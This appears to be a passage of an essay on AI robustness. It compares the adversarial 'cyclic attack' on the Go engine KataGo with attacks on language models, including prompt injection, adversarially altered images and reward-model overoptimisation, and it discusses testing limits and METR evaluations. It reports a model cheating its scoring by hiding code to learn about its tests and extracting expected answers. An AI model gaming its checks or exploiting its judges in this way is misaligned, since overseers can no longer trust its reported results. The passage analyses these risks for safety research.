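4. Robustness need not cost any ordinary strength, because perfect play would have both.
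5. The engines are far better than any human.
6. Even so, the engines are not robust, and three kinds of repair have not made them so.
7. Robustness is therefore likely to be harder to achieve in open-ended use.

The conclusion follows only if Go is at least as favourable to robustness as open-ended use in every important respect. If Go were much harder in one of them, failure there would be weak evidence about other systems.

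The claim about exact rules holds up best. When KataGo loses a game, it has clearly failed, and training can use the result. With a language model, it is often unclear whether an answer counts as a failure. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's models partly on requests for help with misuse and found that even human evaluators often struggled to agree on whether an answer broke the rules. This difficulty is in addition to errors like KataGo's, which occur even when the rules are clear.

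An adversary also has fewer options in Go than against a language model. With about 250 legal moves a turn, ten moves allow roughly 10^24 sequences. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), ten tokens of input allow about 10^47, and agents read whole documents, which are much longer. But the cyclic attack unfolds over more than a hundred moves, and no engine can check every game of that length, so the limited number of moves per turn protects an engine less than it might seem to.

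The argument that Go was a favourable case for robustness is weakest where it relies on self-play to provide an opponent. KataGo's opponent was a copy of itself and misjudged the same groups of stones, which counts against the hope, mentioned by Wang and colleagues, that the adversarial nature of self-play would lead to robustness. Developers can train a language model against attacks devised by people and by other programs, while KataGo's training did not include such attacks until December 2022. In this respect, Go may have been a less favourable case than language models.

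The engine that Tseng and colleagues trained for nine rounds lost about 115 Elo points of ordinary playing strength. But when Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models to withstand attacks while classifying texts, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the models' accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or rose. The tradeoff may be worse for models that write open-ended answers, because they can also resist misuse by refusing harmless requests, which a classification task does not measure.

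Tseng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models still struggled to surpass humans in average performance. These models have improved a great deal since then, so the contrast with Go, where AI is superhuman, has weakened. If it disappears, the argument will have to rest on the rules of Go and the adversary's limited options. Tseng and colleagues conclude only that robustness in open-ended use "will likely be even more challenging". Those features of Go are enough to make that plausible, but not to show that the methods that failed in Go must fail elsewhere.

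### How KataGo differs from a language model

The Go researchers attacked KataGo under favorable conditions. They could run its network on any position as often as they liked, and the network did not change while their adversary trained. A company that offers a language model as a service, by contrast, can limit queries, look for suspicious ones and update the model.

However, many language models are available for download, and an attacker with a copy can study it indefinitely and in more detail than the Go researchers studied KataGo. An attack may also transfer from a model the attacker can study to one they can't. Pelrine, for example, used what he had learned from games against KataGo to beat a bot whose operator had nothing to do with the research. The generous conditions in the Go research are therefore a good reason to expect closely monitored services to be harder to attack, but they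 matter much less for models that anyone can download.

A second difference is that nobody designed the KataGo of 2022 to resist attack, which Tseng and colleagues took as a reason for hope. Their experiments partly answer this objection, since KataGo remained vulnerable after almost a year and a half of repairs. But they left some promising approaches untried, including population methods and the equilibrium-seeking method behind DeepNash, which they suggest might discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train a Go AI to counter them. The sixth premise should therefore be only that self-play and three particular repairs failed, not that robustness in Go is unachievable.

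KataGo also cannot read an explanation of its mistake, whereas a human novice can act on one in the next game and a language model can receive a written warning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a warning helps. It used three related models that take pictures and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. The models had to describe a picture that an attacker had altered to make them produce a particular sentence. In half the tests, the instructions also told the model to be careful and not to let text in the picture influence its answer.

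The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps of adjusting the picture. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's sentence, so a higher loss means a more robust model.

| Adversarial training | Loss without the warning | Loss with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

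The warning clearly helped only the model with extensive adversarial training. The figures are averages of two runs, and those for the untrained model varied a good deal, so the apparent harm from the warning may be due to chance. McDonald and colleagues' explanation is that an instruction can protect a model only if the model can still follow instructions on an altered input. If so, language models' ability to read a warning is an advantage over KataGo, but a warning cannot replace adversarial training.

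Language models also learn from much more varied material than a Go engine trained only on its own games. This helps if the material covers the kind of case an attacker chooses. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games still misjudged rings, which are rare in those games too. More varied data leaves fewer gaps, but an attacker can search for those that remain.

Finally, KataGo lost so often partly because of the nature of Go. An adversary can win the whole game by capturing one large group, whereas a language model that misreads one passage may get only one answer wrong out of many. The 97 per cent win rate is therefore not a reliable forecast of how often attacks on language models will succeed.

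This objection is about how serious an error is, though, not whether attackers can find one. A single mistake by an agent can also be serious. Zaremba and colleagues give the examples of forwarding the wrong email and introducing a security flaw into a program. Unlike a Go engine in a match, an agent can ask a person to approve such steps first, but only if its operator knows which steps need approval.

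### Whether more capable models are more robust

The expectation that better AI will be more robust can mean that a sufficiently capable system must be robust, that capability tends to improve robustness, or that it does so faster than attacks improve. KataGo is a counterexample to the first claim, and one is enough to refute it. Whether capability usually helps is a question about trends, which a single counterexample can't settle.

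Howe and colleagues made the most systematic study of model size. They used ten models from the Pythia family, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and several from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with up to 14 billion. In most tasks, the model sorted texts into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, so weak models' ordinary mistakes did not count as a lack of robustness.

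Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were favourable, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed.

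Newer experiments mostly find that capability helps, though unreliably. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compares agents' scores under normal conditions with their scores when something disturbs their work. If C is the normal score and P the disturbed one, the loss is

100 · (C − P) / C

so an agent that falls from 50 to 40 has lost 20 per cent. The three most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, lost less than half as much as the others on average. But two versions of DeepSeek V4 that differed by a single point on a general capability index differed more than tenfold in their losses on one of the benchmarks.

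*CAVEAT* (2026) reports larger gains. Its test puts an agent in a simulated shop that tries to steer it away from the best purchase for the customer. At low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never made the best purchase, while GPT-5.5 made it 11.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7 per cent. Smaller versions of GPT-5.6 made it 11.7 and 0 per cent of the time. All these models still did worse than expected from their ability to solve the same problems without the steering.

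Progress against one kind of misleading environment does not necessarily carry over to another. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (April 2026) tested five recent agents on false information and on traps that lead an agent down an unproductive path. The average rate at which false information misled agents fell from 58.4 per cent for earlier agents to 42.5 per cent for the newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 26.3 per cent, but still entered 58 per cent of the traps. Qwen 3.5 was close to average on false information and entered 99 per cent of the traps.

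Some competence seems to be necessary for robustness. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) examines how well 21 language models learn a task from examples in their input when someone has tampered with that input. Models that scored below 70 per cent without tampering had almost no robustness. Above that level, robustness generally grew with network capacity, but extra depth brought diminishing returns, and one model with 1.3 billion parameters was less robust than a 590-million-parameter model from the same family.

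Other comparisons found no steady improvement. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three strong models that score the quality of text. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), the agents that did the best work were also the most likely to take harmful actions under attack.

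This last result may arise partly because carrying out an attacker's instructions also takes skill. Zaremba and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes became more successful when a model went from very little reasoning to slightly more, apparently because it couldn't do what the attacker wanted before. A weak agent may therefore appear robust only because it lacks the skill for most tasks, including the attacker's.

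The result can also depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure across 21 models. When the sample grew to 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16, though the uncertainty range still included values close to −0.45. Several of these studies compare only a few models, which is a weak basis for a general rule.

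Another limitation is that many of these tests measure robustness to disturbances, not to the worst input an attacker could find. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that randomly changing how text is split into tokens reduced performance slightly less in larger models, with the loss falling from 14.65 to 10.84 per cent. KataGo would probably also have done well against random disturbances to its games. The evidence supports the view that capability tends to help, but more strongly for unusual conditions in general than for the worst case.

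### More time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and users or developers can often let them work for longer. This resembles giving a Go engine more visits, because the network stays the same and only the computation during use increases.

Zaremba and colleagues tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In some tests, the models had to solve mathematical problems while an attacker who controlled part of the text tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. In others, they had to answer questions from web pages that contained misleading instructions. When the right answer was clear and the attacker's effort was held fixed, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. More effort by the attacker raised the rate again.

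Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing how much reasoning time it had. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning-time settings and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at all three settings in between.

The Zaremba study comes from the company that makes the models, but *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in 12 openly available models from other developers. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in its data in about 75 per cent of cases, up from about 35 per cent. Its success rate at keeping a secret rose from about 60 to 80 per cent. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed, which matches what Zaremba and colleagues found on ambiguous tasks.

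These gains depend on counting only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues also counted a failure if unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. One model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent at 100 tokens to below 20 per cent at 16,000. The explanation is partly arithmetic. If every token has at least a probability p of containing something the attacker wants, the probability that it appears at least once in L tokens is at least

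1 − (1 − p)^L

If p were 0.0001, for example, this would be 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. As Wu and colleagues stress, a model that mentions a planted instruction while deciding to ignore it has done no harm. But the result matters if the reasoning contains a secret and an attacker can read it, or if an agent can act before its reasoning has reached the right conclusion.

More reasoning also helps less against stronger attacks. According to McDonald and colleagues, a version of o1 that could process images misclassified 46 per cent of deliberately altered images, and still misclassified 39 per cent with the most reasoning time that Zaremba and colleagues reported. McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps most when training has already made the model fairly robust to the material in the attack. They tested this on a model that gained little from longer reasoning.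 After they retrained its image-processing component to cope with altered images, the same increase in reasoning time helped considerably.

Go engines follow a similar pattern. Search quickly corrects KataGo's mistakes against the gift attack, but ten million visits did not reliably protect the original network against the cyclic attack, because the network evaluated nearly every position in the search wrongly. In both fields, extra computation works well when the network can identify the right answer once it comes up.

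Current models can gain a lot from more reasoning. In *CAVEAT*'s shop, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases rose from 51.7 per cent at low effort to 90.0 per cent at high effort. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 11.7 to 50.0 per cent at medium effort, but was 48.3 per cent at high effort. Extra search helped KataGo far less against the cyclic adversary. The tests are too different to compare exactly, but the results are a reason not to assume that language models will benefit as little from extra computation as the original KataGo did.

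### Whether defence keeps up with attack

A model can become more robust to today's attacks and still become easier to defeat if attacks improve faster. To study this, Howe and colleagues trained models adversarially in repeated rounds. In each round, they added 200 new attacks on the current model to a collection, then trained the model on a mixture of attacks and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90 to under 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more.

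This training protected the models well against a weaker attack they had not seen. Against a slightly different form of the strong attack, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected against a very different form. KataGo likewise learned to withstand the ring attacks used in its training, then lost to new variations. However, the results for larger language models suggest that defences may generalise better as models grow.

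Howe and colleagues then compared the costs to the two sides. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs for a success rate of 2 per cent on the spam task. On their graph, the relation is roughly

A = k · D^s

where k and s are constants for a given model. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double their computation whenever the defender did. For every model they studied, s was below 1. With an invented value of 0.5, the defender would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much. Howe and colleagues report that s is even lower when the attack differs from the one used in training.

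Larger models have a higher k, so with the same computation for defence, they take more computation to attack. If this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. The Go engine KataGo and its training both grew between 2022 and 2024, but the share of its training computation needed for a successful cyclic attack hardly changed.

The possible reversal is an extrapolation from one defence on small models, and a real attacker can invent a better method instead of putting more resources into an old one. Larger models are also more attractive targets. However, Howe and colleagues point out that more efficient methods of adversarial training might improve the defender's position, and companies combine several defences. Their result is good evidence that attackers had the advantage in the cases they studied, but weak evidence about which side will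 have it with much larger models.

Most of the newer results cannot settle this question, because the tests did not become harder as the models improved. Public competitions provide better evidence, because people adapt their attacks to the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports limited progress in robustness among newer models. GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than GPT-4o, although GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger and scored better on capability tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a later competition, finds only a weak and statistically insignificant link between capability and resistance to attack. The model's family and training appeared to matter more.

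## What exposes rare failures outside games, and what testing can show

Go engines misjudged large ring-shaped groups for years but lost few games because of it, since ordinary opponents almost never build the positions that trigger the error. A similar error in another AI system does harm only if something triggers it. An attacker may look for it, a training process may reward a second system for exploiting it, or ordinary use may trigger it by chance.

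### Attackers and chance

As in Go, a failure's rarity in ordinary use hardly matters to an attacker. If a trading program misprices one unusual combination of orders, a customer who knows the combination can submit it repeatedly. Gleave, McLean and colleagues write that people would have reason to look for such errors in automated trading and critical infrastructure.

A weakness that researchers have demonstrated may still be hard to exploit. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, points out that demonstrations of attacks on machine learning often leave out practical obstacles, such as gaining access to the system or fooling several sensors at once. Go attackers did not face such obstacles, because anyone can play against a public bot.

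Chance can expose a failure that nobody knows about. A service that answers 100 million requests a day and fails badly on one in a million will have 100 bad failures a day. But chance, like self-play, rarely exposes a failure that takes a long plan to reach.

### Optimising against a learned judge

People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers often train a language model using a second network, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they would prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training encourages that kind of answer, even if the language model has no tendency to deceive anyone.

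Even a very rare error can dominate the result. Suppose a judge scores every answer correctly, except that it gives its highest score to one worthless answer in 10,000. If a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability of keeping a worthless one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

The judge is right about 99.99 per cent of all answers, but the chance that it is wrong about the one it selects rises with the number it chooses from. That chance is about 1 per cent for 100 answers, 63 per cent for 10,000 and over 99 per cent for 50,000.

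In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other reward models on its ratings, and then optimised a language model's answers against those. The scores from the reward model in use kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and later fell. When they kept the best of n answers, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

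d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/2β and has disappeared at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than answers chosen without the judge. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

Gleave (2023) argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the problem affects most plans for making advanced AI safe, because they rely on helper systems to train or check a main system. He believes all current machine learning systems have exploitable errors. If the helpers have such errors, training the main system on their scores rewards it for exploiting those errors.

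He considers the risk high for training on reward models and for methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue a question so that a person can judge it more easily. He rates the risk as low to medium for training a system to imitate human examples, because this rewards matching the examples instead of earning a high score, but such a system can do little better than people. He gives the same rating to tools that only check a finished system, because the system gets no direct reward for fooling them. He calls these ratings subjective.

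A check can also become a target indirectly. Gleave expects that developers will be reluctant to abandon an expensive system after one failed check, and will instead change its training and try again. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten faulty systems, and a developer submits ten faulty versions in turn. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

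One objection to Gleave's argument is that developers can keep retraining the judge as the main system learns, so that people correct the judge's errors as they appear. Gleave agrees that this helps if people notice the errors in time. But he points to a system that learned during training to fool its human raters by only appearing to grasp an object. Reward models updated this way also still gave high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits exploitation but can also limit improvement.

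The adversary that beat KataGo started from random play and trained only to win. A language model in this kind of training starts as a competent writer, and the penalty keeps it close to that behaviour, so it explores far fewer of the outputs that might fool its judge. The Go results make it plausible that a judge has serious errors, but they do not show how often a language model will find them during training.

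Recent tests show that current models can find errors in automatic scoring. METR (2026), a non-profit AI evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. It detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The result supports Gleave's assumption that capable systems can exploit the systems that score them. It does not measure overoptimisation, because METR observed a finished model and the scoring did not use a learned judge.

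### What a test without failures establishes

Most tests use a sample of inputs and count the failures. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^3000

A system with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and a system with a higher rate has a smaller chance. Passing them all therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. More generally, n trials without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

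The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 3,000 trials were 500 tasks attempted six times each, and the outcome depended entirely on the task, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3/500, or 0.6 per cent.

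The trials also have to resemble the system's actual use. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warns that testing specific cases gives only limited evidence of how completely a machine learning system covers its task. A network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that are very hard to interpret, unlike the general rules that programmers write in ordinary software, which others can read.

None of this limits how often a system can fail when an opponent chooses the inputs. Suppose one in every million possible requests makes a system fail. A test with 3,000 random requests would find no failures 99.7 per cent of the time, and its conclusion about ordinary use would be correct. But an attacker who had found one failing request could send it repeatedly, and the system would fail every time.

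### Reliability in METR's time horizons

Reliability can lag well behind capability even without an attacker. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's probability of success from the time a person needs. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. That length is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it.

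Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80 per cent horizon is just over three hours according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, and four hours according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On either figure, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent cuts the horizon to a quarter or less.

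In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 per cent. METR explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon accurately would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR's curve gives a rough idea of what such a measurement might show. The curve is logistic, so the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50 per cent, 4 to 1 at 80 per cent and 99 to 1 at 99 per cent. The logarithm of 99 is 3.3 times that of 4, so the 99 per cent horizon is 3.3 times as far from the 50 per cent horizon on the logarithmic scale as the 80 per cent horizon is. If the 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours and the 80 per cent horizon is four hours, the 99 per cent horizon would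 be about ten minutes. If the 80 per cent horizon is three hours instead, the 99 per cent horizon would be about four minutes. These figures are only an illustration, because they extend the curve well beyond what the data can support.

Reliability has kept improving despite the lag. METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, the 80 per cent horizon would reach 16 hours about eight to ten months after the 50 per cent horizon did.

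METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all are meant to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The human completion times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who already knows the project. METR has also found that agents do much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

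Results from ordinary work are also lower. Naam estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Comparing these figures directly with METR's would exaggerate the difference, because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

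All these figures measure reliability over a set of tasks, not worst-case performance. METR's original paper, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, acknowledges that none of its tasks involved other autonomous agents and that very few punished mistakes. An agent that succeeded on 99 per cent of such tasks could still fail every time against someone who had found an input that makes it fail.

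### Testing with attackers

The Go experiments suggest that a test of worst-case performance should use attackers who adapt to the defence. The retrained KataGo would have passed a test against the original cyclic adversary alone, but Tseng and colleagues report that training that adversary further brought its win rate back up to as much as 92 per cent, depending on how much KataGo searched.

Image classifiers can also appear more robust than they are. Gleave describes work from 2017 in which researchers trained classifiers on slightly altered images. Attackers usually find harmful alterations by calculating how small changes to an image affect the network's output. The training made this calculation uninformative without removing the errors, so the usual attacks failed, but images that fooled another network still fooled these classifiers. An adaptive attacker would try both methods. Even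 if every method fails, the system may still have a weakness that none of them can reveal.

Reporting how much computation an attack took gives more information than reporting only whether it succeeded. Cryptographers similarly judge a cipher partly by the work needed to break it. Gleave notes that the Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999 largely because its key was too short, while its 2001 successor is still believed to be secure in practice. He hopes AI defences might eventually reach a similar level of security.

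For an AI system, however, the easiest known attack sets only an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs. Finding an attack can also take much more effort than using it. Pelrine, for example, learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games alone. The last adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained separately against their final defender won 13 per cent of its games even without using search itself. Training compute is therefore most useful for judging how likely someone is to discover a weakness, and is a poor guide to how many people can exploit it afterwards.

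Each repair also needs to be tested against attackers that were not involved in developing it, like the separately trained adversary in the nine-round Go experiment. That test was limited because the adversary used the same training method as the others. Human testers, or programs trained in quite different ways, might find weaknesses that this method misses.

### Protection in use

Limits on the number of queries per user slow an attacker down. The cyclic adversary learned from about a million games. At 100 games a day, one account would need 27 years to play that many, but a thousand accounts could do it in ten days. Limits also don't stop an attack that was developed on a freely available system and transfers to the protected one. Nor can they protect a reward model from the language model it is used to train, because training requires a very large number of scores from the reward model.

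Updating a system after a failure can prevent the same failure from recurring, but only if someone notices it. A lost game of Go is obvious, but a security flaw in AI-written code may go unnoticed for months. An update may also leave similar failures in place, as KataGo's repairs did. Gleave warns that if a system learns automatically from its use, an attacker can influence what it learns. Updating therefore works best where single failures are easy to notice and do little damage, and is a poor safeguard where the first failure could be catastrophic.

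In 2023, Gleave, McLean and colleagues advised against using AI systems, for now, where security depends on them. They also urged serious caution in safety-critical uses, where a system could fail and hurt someone even without an attacker, because conditions in use always differ somewhat from those in training.

Outside evaluators can look for problems that a developer has missed or has reason to play down, but they depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days for a preliminary evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The evaluation examined the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. In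 a later METR report on Anthropic, some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk were redacted, according to a METR statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Using several AI systems as judges catches more faults than using one only if their errors differ. If two judges each miss one fault in a hundred and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one fault in 10,000. If they miss the same faults, together they will miss one in a hundred, as each would alone. For instance, a panel of KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would still have judged many doomed rings of stones to be safe.
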